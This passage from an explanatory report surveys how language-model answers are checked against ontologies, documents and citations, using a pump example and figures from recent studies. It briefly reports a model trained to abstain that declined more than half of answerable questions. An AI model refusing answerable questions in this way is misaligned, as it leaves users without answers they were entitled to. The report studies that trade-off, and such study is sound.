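- **Domain:** only pumps pump into things, so the program flags a query in which a tank does the pumping.
- **Range:** pumps pump only into tanks, so it flags a query for pumps that pump into a valve.
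- **Disjointness:** nothing is both a pump and a tank, so it flags a query that requires one item to be both.
- **Declaration:** the ontology must list every class and relation that the query uses.

The next table shows an error that these tests catch, a false alarm and a miss.

| Question | What the model's query asks for | Result of the check | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What feeds tank T-3? | What T-3 pumps into | Flagged, because T-3 is a tank | Wrong query (caught) |
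| When did the plant install P-101? | The "installedOn" date of P-101 | Flagged, because the ontology does not list "installedOn" | Correct query (false alarm) |
| What is the temperature limit of P-101? | The temperature limit of P-102 | Passed, because P-102 is a pump and pumps have limits | Wrong query (missed) |

The first query returns nothing, so an engineer might notice the error without an ontology, but the third returns 120 °C, which looks like a normal answer.

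A reasoner would use the domain rule to infer that T-3 is a pump, but a check usually treats the rule as a constraint and flags any subject not recorded as a pump. Treating the rule as a constraint catches more errors, but it also flags correct queries when records are incomplete. If the plant lists P-105 only as "rotating equipment", the check will flag a correct query about where P-105 pumps to.

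### The 2024 check and its repair loop

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, built the Ontology-based Query Check for the 2023 insurance benchmark, on which GPT-4 had often followed a wrong path or reversed a relation. It works in four steps:

1. A program takes the triples from the query and replaces each gap with a placeholder, which turns the query into a small graph.
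2. It compares this graph with the ontology, using eight fixed rules and no language model.
3. Each broken rule produces a message. If a query has an agent "sold by" a policy, the message explains that the subject of this relation must be a policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the query and the messages, and rewrites the query. The program checks it again, for up to three rounds. If the query still fails, the system reports the answer as unknown.

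| Rule | What it flags | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Double domain | One thing is the subject of two relations that require incompatible types | 37.5% |
| Domain–range | One thing is the object of one relation and the subject of another, and the required types are incompatible | 22.8% |
| IRI output | The query returns an internal identifier, not a readable name | 18.4% |
| Subject output | The same fault, detected because the returned item is the subject of a triple | 11.9% |
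| Domain | The subject has the wrong type | 4.7% |
| Incorrect property | The ontology does not list the relation | 4.3% |
| Range | The object has the wrong type | 0.4% |
| Double range | One thing is the object of two relations that require incompatible types | 0.1% |

With the check and repairs, the system answered 72.6% of questions correctly, reported 8% as unknown and got 19.4% wrong. Allemang and Sequeda report a gain of 29.7 percentage points, but the gain was probably closer to 18. Their baseline, a "first time" accuracy of 42.9%, counts only correct queries that also passed the check at the first attempt. The same prompt without the check scored 54.2% in 2023. The two baselines may differ largely because the check flagged correct queries as wrong. If the two runs are comparable, it flagged about a fifth of the correct queries.

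The repair step does not show the model the user's question again, so the model can produce a query that satisfies the ontology but no longer matches the question. About 21% of the answers the system gave were wrong, although every query behind them had passed the check. The experiment also had no control in which GPT-4 tried again without the check's messages. The researchers' employer, data.world, uses the check in its product.

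SPARQL-LLM, the system for biological databases described earlier, has a similar validator. *LLM-based SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language over Federated Knowledge Graphs* (2024) tested an early version on 13 questions and found that validation raised GPT-4o's score from 0.85 to 0.91. Smeros and colleagues later found that accuracy fell when they removed the validator, but warn that it cannot guarantee that a query has the right meaning. Accuracy figures like these give only a check's net effect, so they don't show how many errors it caught or how many correct answers it spoiled.

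### Measuring catches and false alarms separately

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, counted the two separately. Seven models each answered 210 questions about the protein database UniProt three times, giving 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 included a query that the checks could test, and about 15.5% of those were wrong. The researchers also planted 9,753 faults in correct queries and used 3,630 correct queries to measure false alarms. They registered their main claims before running the test questions.

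They compared checks built from three sources of ontology:

- **Published:** the curated ontology that UniProt provides, used without changes.
- **Data-derived:** a summary of which classes and relations occur together in the data at least five times.
- **Model-written:** ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from this summary and some sample records. It wrote three from the real names, and three more from "masked" summaries with meaningless codes in place of names, which made it harder to rely on memories of UniProt's own ontology.

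| Check | Real answers: wrong ones flagged | Real answers: correct ones flagged | Planted faults flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry if the query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, first | 6.7% | 3.2% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Model-written, second | 8.6% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.3% |
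| Model-written, third | 43.4% | 24.3% | 69.6% | 29.4% |
| Model-written, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Published and data-derived together | 19.5% | 17.8% | 80.0% | 23.6% |

On real answers, 17.1% of the flags from the published ontology's check were on wrong answers, compared with 15.5% for random flags, a difference that could be due to chance. For the data-derived check, the figure was 29.9%, but it missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

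Every check looks much better on planted faults than on real wrong answers. Most planted faults cause a query to return nothing, so a program that retries any query with no results caught 79% of them, with no false alarms and no ontology. Real wrong answers almost always come with plausible results, and the same program caught only 2.5% of them.

Older checks did poorly too. SPARQL-LLM's validator flagged 5.5% of the wrong answers and 6.5% of the correct ones. The eight rules from 2024 flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones. Two of those rules flag any query that returns identifiers, and the agents in this study had to submit identifiers. This probably explains most of the false alarms. The other six rules flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers and 22.1% of the correct ones.

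The next table shows the main registered comparisons, in percentage points. All use the planted faults and correct queries except the last two, which use real answers. The comparisons give each question equal weight, so their results differ slightly from the rates above.

| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Correct queries flagged: published minus data-derived | +8.6 (6.0 to 11.2) |
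| Wrong-type faults caught: published minus data-derived | −22.3 (−23.5 to −21.0) |
| Correct queries flagged: published minus masked | +15.7 (13.7 to 17.9) |
| Net detection: two checks together minus published alone | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.4) |
| Net detection: two checks together minus data-derived alone | −10.6 (−12.2 to −9.2) |
| Accuracy with the ontology in the prompt: published minus data-derived | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.9) |
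| Accuracy after a retry: specific message minus "Please re-check your answer" | +0.2 (−3.2 to 3.1) |

Combining the two checks therefore brought no net gain, and neither did telling the model which rule it had broken. Orzechowski and colleagues had predicted that both tests would be inconclusive, so either change may still have a small benefit. Still, the second result suggests that some of the gain from the 2024 repair loop came from giving the model another attempt.

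### How the planted faults favour the data-derived ontology

The 22-point difference on wrong-type faults is less impressive than it looks. The researchers built the data-derived ontology from the same data that the queries search, so its check cannot flag a combination that occurs at least five times in that data. They also chose the faults using the ontology's map of which classes and relations occur together, replacing each original item with another that was two or four steps away on the map.

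Suppose pumps and valves in the plant's data both have a seal material, and valves and tanks both have a pressure rating. Pumps are two steps from valves, through the shared relation, and four steps from tanks. Replacing "pump" with "tank" in a query about seals produces a combination that never occurs in the data, which is what the data-derived check is designed to detect. When the replacement was only two steps away, the difference between the two ontologies shrank to 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

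The type of fault mattered more than the source of the ontology:

| Planted fault | Query returns nothing | Published | Data-derived | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Item of the wrong type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Different item of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Looking up P-102 when the question is about P-101 is a fault of the third type. A change of meaning might be asking for the lowest temperature limit when the user wants the highest. All the classes and relations still fit together, so no rule is broken. One model-written ontology caught 25.7% of the changes of meaning, but it also flagged more correct queries than any other ontology, so this result isn't evidence that it can detect such faults.

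Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged. They judged that structural checks could have caught almost none of them, even with a correct ontology. Where the annotators agreed on the type of error, 21 queries had followed a wrong path through the graph and 13 had used a wrong filter or scope.

### Why correct answers fail the check

To find the source of the false alarms, Orzechowski and colleagues added the published ontology's tests one kind at a time:

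| Tests applied | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Plus domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Plus disjointness | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Plus declaration | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The domain and range tests flagged correct answers about as often as wrong ones, and the disjointness rules added nothing. The declaration test more than doubled the catch rate, but because most of the answers were correct, it added about four false alarms for each additional wrong answer it caught. In an audit of 32 false alarms, the annotators agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of those, the ontology was missing a term, and in the other 11, the check had treated a missing record as an error.

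Published ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology defines the values of one property as decimal numbers, but all 139 are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four relations that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. Checks against Rhea's published ontology flagged 23% to 63% of correct answers, depending on the model.

The check raised the most false alarms on a private graph of nearly a billion triples, where most of the data used different names from the ontology. It flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, it flagged 70% to 85%, perhaps because more of the ontology's rules now applied. A developer can measure the false alarm rate before deployment by running the check on queries known to be correct.

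### What one retry does to 1,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 250 are wrong. At the rates measured on UniProt, the published ontology's check would flag about 47 of the wrong answers (18.9%) and 126 of the 750 correct ones (16.8%). When the models in the study retried flagged answers, they fixed 28.3% of the wrong ones and made 1.0% of the correct ones wrong. At those rates, one retry would fix about 13 of the assistant's answers and make about 1 correct answer wrong.

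| Ontology behind the check | Wrong flagged | Correct flagged | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 47 | 126 | 13 | 1 | +12 |
| Data-derived | 21 | 26 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Model-written, first | 17 | 24 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Model-written, third | 109 | 182 | 33 | 11 | +22 |

The published ontology's check raised accuracy from 75.0% to 76.2% and required 173 retries. The median retry in the study used about 66,000 tokens. Nearly three quarters of the check's flags were false alarms, but accuracy still rose because the models usually kept a correct answer when the system challenged it. They kept far fewer correct answers with the first model-written ontology. Its check raised only 24 false alarms, but retries turned 24.2% of the flagged correct answers wrong and fixed only 11.4% of the wrong ones, counting a retry with no final answer as wrong. These percentages represent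 only about 22 spoiled and 4 fixed answers, so they could easily differ in another test.

Whether a check helps also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, then:

**change in accuracy = w × catch rate × share fixed − (1 − w) × false-alarm rate × share spoiled**

At these rates, the published ontology's check breaks even when about 3% of answers are wrong, and the first model-written ontology's check breaks even when about half are wrong. This assumes the rates stay the same on easier and harder questions, which they may not. On questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 12% of the time, and the published ontology's check caught 34% of its wrong answers about UniProt.

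### A language model as the judge

A second language model, or the same one in a new role, can also check answers. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, a model acting as judge was given the question, the query, the results and the answer. It flagged 40.3% of the wrong answers and 16.2% of the correct ones, and 31.3% of the answers it flagged were wrong. It also caught all 41 planted changes of meaning that it examined, because it could compare the query with the question.

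Yet when the models retried the answers that the judge had flagged, they fixed 40 wrong answers and spoiled 83 correct ones. They changed about 18% of the correct answers that the judge flagged, compared with 1% of those flagged by the published ontology's check. For the 1,000 answers above, the judge would flag about 101 wrong answers and 122 correct ones, and one retry would fix 19 and spoil 22. Retrying would fix more answers than it spoiled only if more than about 28% of the answers were wrong.

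Self-correction does the same kind of damage in materials science. In *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), five models answered questions from university textbooks, looked for problems in their answers and revised them. The revisions improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In about 70% of the cases where a model spoiled a correct answer, it had first reported a problem that did not exist. The loss was greatest on easy questions, where more of the first answers were correct.

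*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports better results for chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and then revises the draft. On three difficult benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its correct answers wrong. By the formula above, revising at these rates improves accuracy only if more than about 16% of the draft answers are wrong, so it would make an assistant that is right 90% of the time less accurate.

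Database queries in SQL show a similar effect. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one self-correction method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 58.2% but lowered a stronger system's from 71.4% to 61.3%. Every query that fixed rules flagged did contain an error, but the rules found only 6.5% of the errors. A model trained to recognise 12 types of error found 76%, and 80% of its flags were right. Even so, repairs based on its flags raised the stronger system's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

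A judge can do even more damage if it cannot see the material the answer has to match. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using instructions that a program could verify. When a judge saw only the response, revisions based on its reports fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When the model was told to revise without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Revisions based on reports from a judge that also saw the instructions did slightly better than those made without a report. For the plant, a judge that cannot see the equipment table should not be able to trigger a rewrite of the temperature limit.

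### The same ontology before and after the answer

An ontology may be more useful in the prompt than as a check, at least for weaker models. On UniProt, Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7% of the questions correctly with no ontology, 44.4% with the published ontology in its prompt, and 52.7% with the one derived from the data. When the prompt had no ontology, checking answers against the published one and retrying raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95% and 96% with or without an ontology, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly worse with either ontology than with none.

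Much of the data-derived ontology's average advantage of 2.1 points therefore comes from weaker models. Orzechowski and colleagues could not show that the two ontologies were equivalent to within three points for the two models they had selected in advance. On Rhea, the advantage appeared only with the two weakest models.

A check is less useful when the model has already seen the same ontology. The share of wrong answers caught by the published ontology's check was 14.3 percentage points lower when that ontology was in the prompt than when the data-derived one was, as expected if the model had already avoided errors the check could detect. It therefore makes sense to put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and check answers against the published one. With this arrangement, one retry raised accuracy on UniProt by an average of 1.0 point, but lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a company's graph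 by 3.8 points.

### Checking prose against documents

Many engineering assistants answer from manuals and never write a database query. Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a check for such answers in engineering design, called CoVe-RAG+. It combines chain-of-verification with retrieval:

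1. The system searches standards, design data and simulation reports, and the model drafts an answer.
2. The model identifies each factual claim in the draft, turns it into a question and answers the question from the documents.
3. If its confidence is low, the system searches again and the model repeats the test.
4. The final answer contains the verified claims, and a report marks the others for the user to examine.

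On the FActScore measure described earlier, self-verification from memory scored 55.9, ordinary retrieval 60.8 and the combination 71.4. The paper's headline improvement of 28% is over self-verification alone, and the improvement over retrieval is 17%. Five mechanical engineers also rated a sample of 100 answers for accuracy, giving the combination 4.6 out of 5 and self-verification 3.8.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from checking claims and how much from the extra searches. Testing a system that searched again without checking claims would separate the two effects. Joseph reports no false-alarm rate, and the models were older ones. Marking a doubtful claim for an engineer is safer than rewriting it automatically, because a false alarm then takes the engineer some time to read but does not change a correct answer.

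An approach that needs fewer resources is to compare the wording of the answer with that of the documents. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026), a program does this without an ontology. It builds a small graph from the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer, linking two texts if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.4. It then calculates five measures, including the share of sentences linked to a passage and how closely the passages resemble each other.

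Shen tested this on 5,767 answers from six older models. The five measures together separated answers with hallucinations from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.556, where 0.5 is chance. The share of linked sentences alone did slightly better, at 0.589. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, answers with hallucinations looked better supported, on average, than those without. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a keyboard included an unsupported step but got a perfect score because it closely followed the passages' wording.

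The evidence for this reversal is weak. The reversal disappeared for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B at a threshold of 0.5, and for GPT-4 at 0.6. Only about six of GPT-4's test answers contained hallucinations. Even so, the method could miss a wrong number in an answer about the plant. "P-101 can handle liquid at up to 120 °C" differs from the correct sentence by one number, so their embeddings will probably be very similar.

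Kumar and colleagues built their graph with a small model that tests whether one statement follows from another. On answers based on supplied sources, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that reworded their sources, flagging 96% of the summaries with hallucinations and 92% of the correct ones.

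## What can be guaranteed, and when should the assistant decline?

Checks catch some wrong answers, but an engineer also needs to know how many remain. Developers sometimes describe an assistant's errors as "bounded", but the evidence for that can be anything from a logical proof to an average on one test.

| Basis | Example | What is assured | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | The bulletin number must come from the register | The number is in the register | It is the right bulletin |
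| Logical derivation | A reasoner derives that P-101 is a pump | The conclusion follows from the ontology and the recorded facts | Those are true, or the query matched the question |
| Statistics | A filter calibrated to a 10% error target | At least 90% of filtered answers are free of errors on average, if new questions resemble the graded ones | A particular answer is correct or useful |
| Observed average | About 7% of recommended tools were not in an inventory | The rate on that test | The rate on other questions |

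Derivation is the easiest of these to overrate, because a derived answer is certain to be true only if the ontology is true and the model translated the question correctly. Suppose the plant's ontology contains the false rule that EPDM seals tolerate 120 °C. A reasoner will correctly derive that the EPDM seal on P-101 tolerates 120 °C, which is false. Now suppose the rule is corrected to "EPDM seals tolerate water at up to 90 °C", and an engineer asks whether P-101 can handle mineral oil at 80 °C. If the model's query checks only whether 80 °C is within the limit, the reasoner will answer yes. It will have used only true rules and valid steps, but the oil will make the seal swell.

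An observed average is more informative when the test questions are a random sample of the questions users ask. If experts find no errors in 300 answers to such questions, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would almost always have produced at least one error. This holds only while the model, the knowledge base and the mix of questions users ask stay the same.

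### How conformal factuality works

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to meet an error target by deleting doubtful claims. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that needs few assumptions about the model. It has five steps:

1. A model splits each answer into atomic claims.
2. A program scores each claim for how likely it is to be true. One of the scores has the model answer the question five more times and counts how many of those answers contain the claim.
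3. People grade the claims in n calibration answers. For each answer, the developer finds the safe threshold, which is the lowest score threshold that removes every wrong claim.
4. The developer sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target.
5. In each new answer, the program deletes the claims that score below the chosen threshold, and a model joins the rest into a text.

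Suppose the answer about pump P-101 is one of 99 calibration answers. Its true claims, about the seal and mineral oil, score 0.95 and 0.80. The wrong temperature scores 0.70 and the other two false claims score less, so the safe threshold for this answer is just above 0.70. For a 10% error target, (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th-lowest safe threshold, say 0.75. The other nine answers have higher safe thresholds, so they would still contain a wrong claim after filtering.

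If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the thresholds are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so the filter removes every wrong claim. Everything left in the answer is therefore correct with 90% probability, or slightly more if some thresholds are tied. For other numbers of answers and other targets, this probability is at least 1 − α.

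This proof requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The guaranteed rate is also an average over questions. If three quarters of the questions are about pumps and the rest are about valves, an assistant could meet the target by being right 98% of the time about pumps and 66% about valves. The rate is also averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so with one particular set of 99 answers the true rate can easily be three points higher or lower. "Correct" means whatever the graders accepted, so if they checked claims against an outdated table, the guarantee is about agreement with that table.

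The number of graded answers also limits how low the error target can usefully be set. With 99 graded answers, any target below 1% makes the method delete every claim, which meets the target because an empty answer contains no errors.

### How much of an answer survives

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even random numbers, but a poor method removes many true claims along with the false ones. In 2024 results on biographies written by GPT-4, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about a quarter to 80% and kept around half of the claims.

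Stricter targets have since shown significant drawbacks. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times per question. The table shows averages for 60 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
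| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

Of every 100 answers to the Natural Questions, which are real search queries, about 65 are fully supported without a filter and 35 contain an unsupported claim. At the 95% target, about 15 are fully supported, two contain an unsupported claim and 83 are empty. The system meets its target because empty answers count as successes. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports similar losses with two older models, where between 10% and 51% of answers still had content at the 95% target.

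A better set-up would probably lose less. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time, so at the 95% target the worst calibration answer set the threshold. Their score multiplies two similarities between embeddings, and embeddings barely distinguish "90 °C" from "120 °C". GPT-6 Luna also judged which of its own claims the evidence supported, so the last column depends on its judgement.

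Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on answers that differed from the graded ones in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without errors fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones. The share of answers without errors dropped sharply as the number of replacements rose. Putting the same proportion of false claims in the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

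A plant that switches to a new model, or buys pumps from a new maker, should therefore have experts grade a new set of answers before it relies on the old threshold. Small models that check whether a text supports a claim can do the scoring. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they matched or beat large language models as scorers, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Questions outside the knowledge base

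An engineer asks whether P-101 can pump mineral oil, and the equipment table has no entry on oil. The assistant has four options.

- **Answer from memory.** The engineer may get the true warning that EPDM swells, but may also read that EPDM is a natural rubber. OA-RAG, the system that queries a reasoner, does this when it finds no evidence.
- **Answer from memory and label the claim as ungrounded.** This keeps the warning and tells the engineer what to check. The label should come from a program that compares the claim with the table, because a model's own citations are a poor guide to where its claims came from.
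- **Ask for a missing condition.** This works if the engineer knows something that the assistant needs, such as the liquid or the unit. It can't fill a gap in the table.
- **Decline.** This avoids a false claim but also loses the warning. It is more useful if the assistant identifies the gap and who might fill it.

The assistant can decide whether to answer or decline separately for each claim. It could give the seal material from the table, add the warning about oil as general knowledge, and decline to give a temperature limit for oil. If it remembers a warning wrongly, the engineer usually just has to phone the maker, but a wrongly remembered limit can destroy a seal, so it makes sense to be strictest about numbers.

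Models often make claims that their reference material does not support, but a short instruction can reduce this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on three-part questions about topics such as visas and university admission, with reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and to admit gaps cut these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. With this instruction, Llama withheld only 7% of the answers that the material did contain, and Haiku withheld none.

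In the remaining errors, which were harder to see, the models made the material sound more definite than it was, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". In the answers to covered parts, a weak judge found such additions 2% and 8% of the time, and a stronger one found them 17% and 19% of the time. The test is a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, but this error matters in engineering, where "most EPDM compounds" and "EPDM" can have different limits.

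*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a harder test that lets models use both their memory and retrieved passages. The test has 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features that players documented only after the date of the searchable collection. The table shows averages over 27 models, some tested both with and without reasoning.

| Method | Unanswerable questions on which the model admitted it lacked the answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
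|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models more accurate and more likely to decline questions they couldn't answer, but further searches undid part of the improvement in declining. One model correctly declined a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An assistant that searches repeatedly for a new pump may likewise answer from the row for an old one. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at declining when they lacked an answer.

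Many of the failures were denials. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would give 0 points. The armour exists and gives 4. The model had treated anything missing from the collection as nonexistent (a closed-world reading), but the collection was out of date. A plant's assistant could likewise deny the existence of a service bulletin issued last week, so its instructions should mention that newer documents may exist. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such an instruction helps.

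The different instructions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, since Mohammadi's added sentence ruled out answers from memory. But an instruction to use only the retrieved text can do harm when the search is imperfect. When Thakur and colleagues tried such an instruction from another benchmark, models declined many questions they could have answered.

### Coverage against error

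Coverage is the share of questions an assistant answers. Declining more questions lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate among the remaining answers only if the assistant declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) used questions with misleading evidence to test a program that estimates how far an answer can be trusted. The counts per 100 questions follow from the paper's published accuracies.

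| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 47 | 52.6% |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 62.0% |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | 78.0% |

Declining the 20 least certain questions loses three right answers and avoids 17 wrong ones. Declining the next 30 loses about 11 right answers and avoids 19 wrong ones, which is less favourable but still worthwhile unless an error does little harm. As with a confidence target, where to stop depends on how much harm an error does.

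Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of a small Qwen model trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The trade-offs achieved by this model and two similar ones were no better than the best achieved by ordinary models.

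Better evidence can increase the number of right answers while reducing the number of wrong ones. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an assistant for research groups that answered 62.8% of questions, compared with 84.4% for the bare model. Of the answers given, 10.4% were wrong, compared with 51.8% for the bare model. Per 100 questions, that means about 56 right answers instead of 41, and six or seven wrong ones instead of 44. Declining alone can't increase the number of right answers, so the assistant must also have correctly answered some questions that the bare model didn't.

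### Why a citation is not proof

Developers often offer citations as the user's safeguard. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use.

A program can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up, but models still sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, about 7% of 2,736 orthopaedic references were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail.

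Unsupported statements are a bigger problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. After correcting for their automatic checker's mistakes, they estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. An overview's medical accuracy, graded against doctors' criteria, was unrelated to how well its statements matched their sources.

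Scientific answers have similar problems. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations of real sources in answers to biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in the remaining 15.9%. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some support in the full papers.

More searching may make citations worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that sources supported between 39% and 77% of the cited claims in research reports by 11 commercial models. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right topic. The method could explain part of the fall, because it applies each citation to all the uncited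 sentences before it in a passage, and the citation may not have been intended for all of them.

Exact quotations are easier to check because a program can confirm that the words appear in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to support each claim about heart disease and diabetes care with a quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one case it recommended low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation confirmed only the dose. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections for better quotations, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The best of the 14 models reached 78.3% without this help.

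A citation can also misrepresent where a claim came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. Six older models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages.

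If the maker lowers the limit for P-101 from 90 °C to 80 °C and the plant updates its table, a model trained on the old table could still write 90 °C and cite the new row. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, a program that tests whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting such cases, even when it read the cited passage. But for one Qwen model, the remembered value appeared in the cited passage in none of 35 cases, while values taken from the passages appeared there 96.5% of the time. For a number such as a temperature limit, simply searching the cited row for the figure would therefore be a better check.

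## What if the knowledge base is wrong or written by a model?

A cited figure can match the equipment table and still be wrong. If somebody has wrongly entered 120 °C as the limit for P-101, a search will put that figure in the prompt, a query will return it, and a check against the table will pass it. The model may repeat the error even if it would have answered correctly without the table, as the earlier experiment with false documents showed. A grounded assistant's reliability is therefore limited by that of the people or programs that write and maintain its knowledge base.

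### How people build one, and how long it takes

A team at the plant might work in five steps:

1. **List the questions.** Ontology engineers call these competency questions. "How hot can mineral oil be in P-101?" shows that the table needs a column for the liquid.
2. **Choose the sources.** The team decides which source takes priority when two disagree, such as the maker's data sheet over a distributor's catalogue, and records the edition and page of each.
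3. **Model the facts.** The team decides what counts as one item and which conditions belong to each fact. A limit may need a liquid, a unit and a duration.
4. **Review.** An expert who did not write the entries compares them with the sources, and the team tries the questions from step 1.
5. **Keep versions.** Each entry has a date and an owner, old values stay on file, and certain events, such as replacing a seal, require a new check.

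Few figures for the labour have been published. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, a study of software settings, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) report that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected 5 to 10 rules per expert per day. At that rate, one expert would need three to six days for the 30 entries in Kitware's fluid-dynamics file, and 100 to 200 days for 1,000 rules.

Reviewing a draft is probably faster than writing one. In Srinivasan and Menzies' experiment, nine experts reviewed 61 rules that a model had proposed. Each exchanged 6 to 10 emails with the researchers over 5 to 17 days. The longest reply was 19 lines, and most follow-up replies were one to three. The researchers did not record working hours, and the experts were unpaid, so we can't calculate a cost from these figures. The figures also exclude upkeep, which may cost more than construction for a table that changes every time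 a fitter replaces a seal.

### How errors enter and spread

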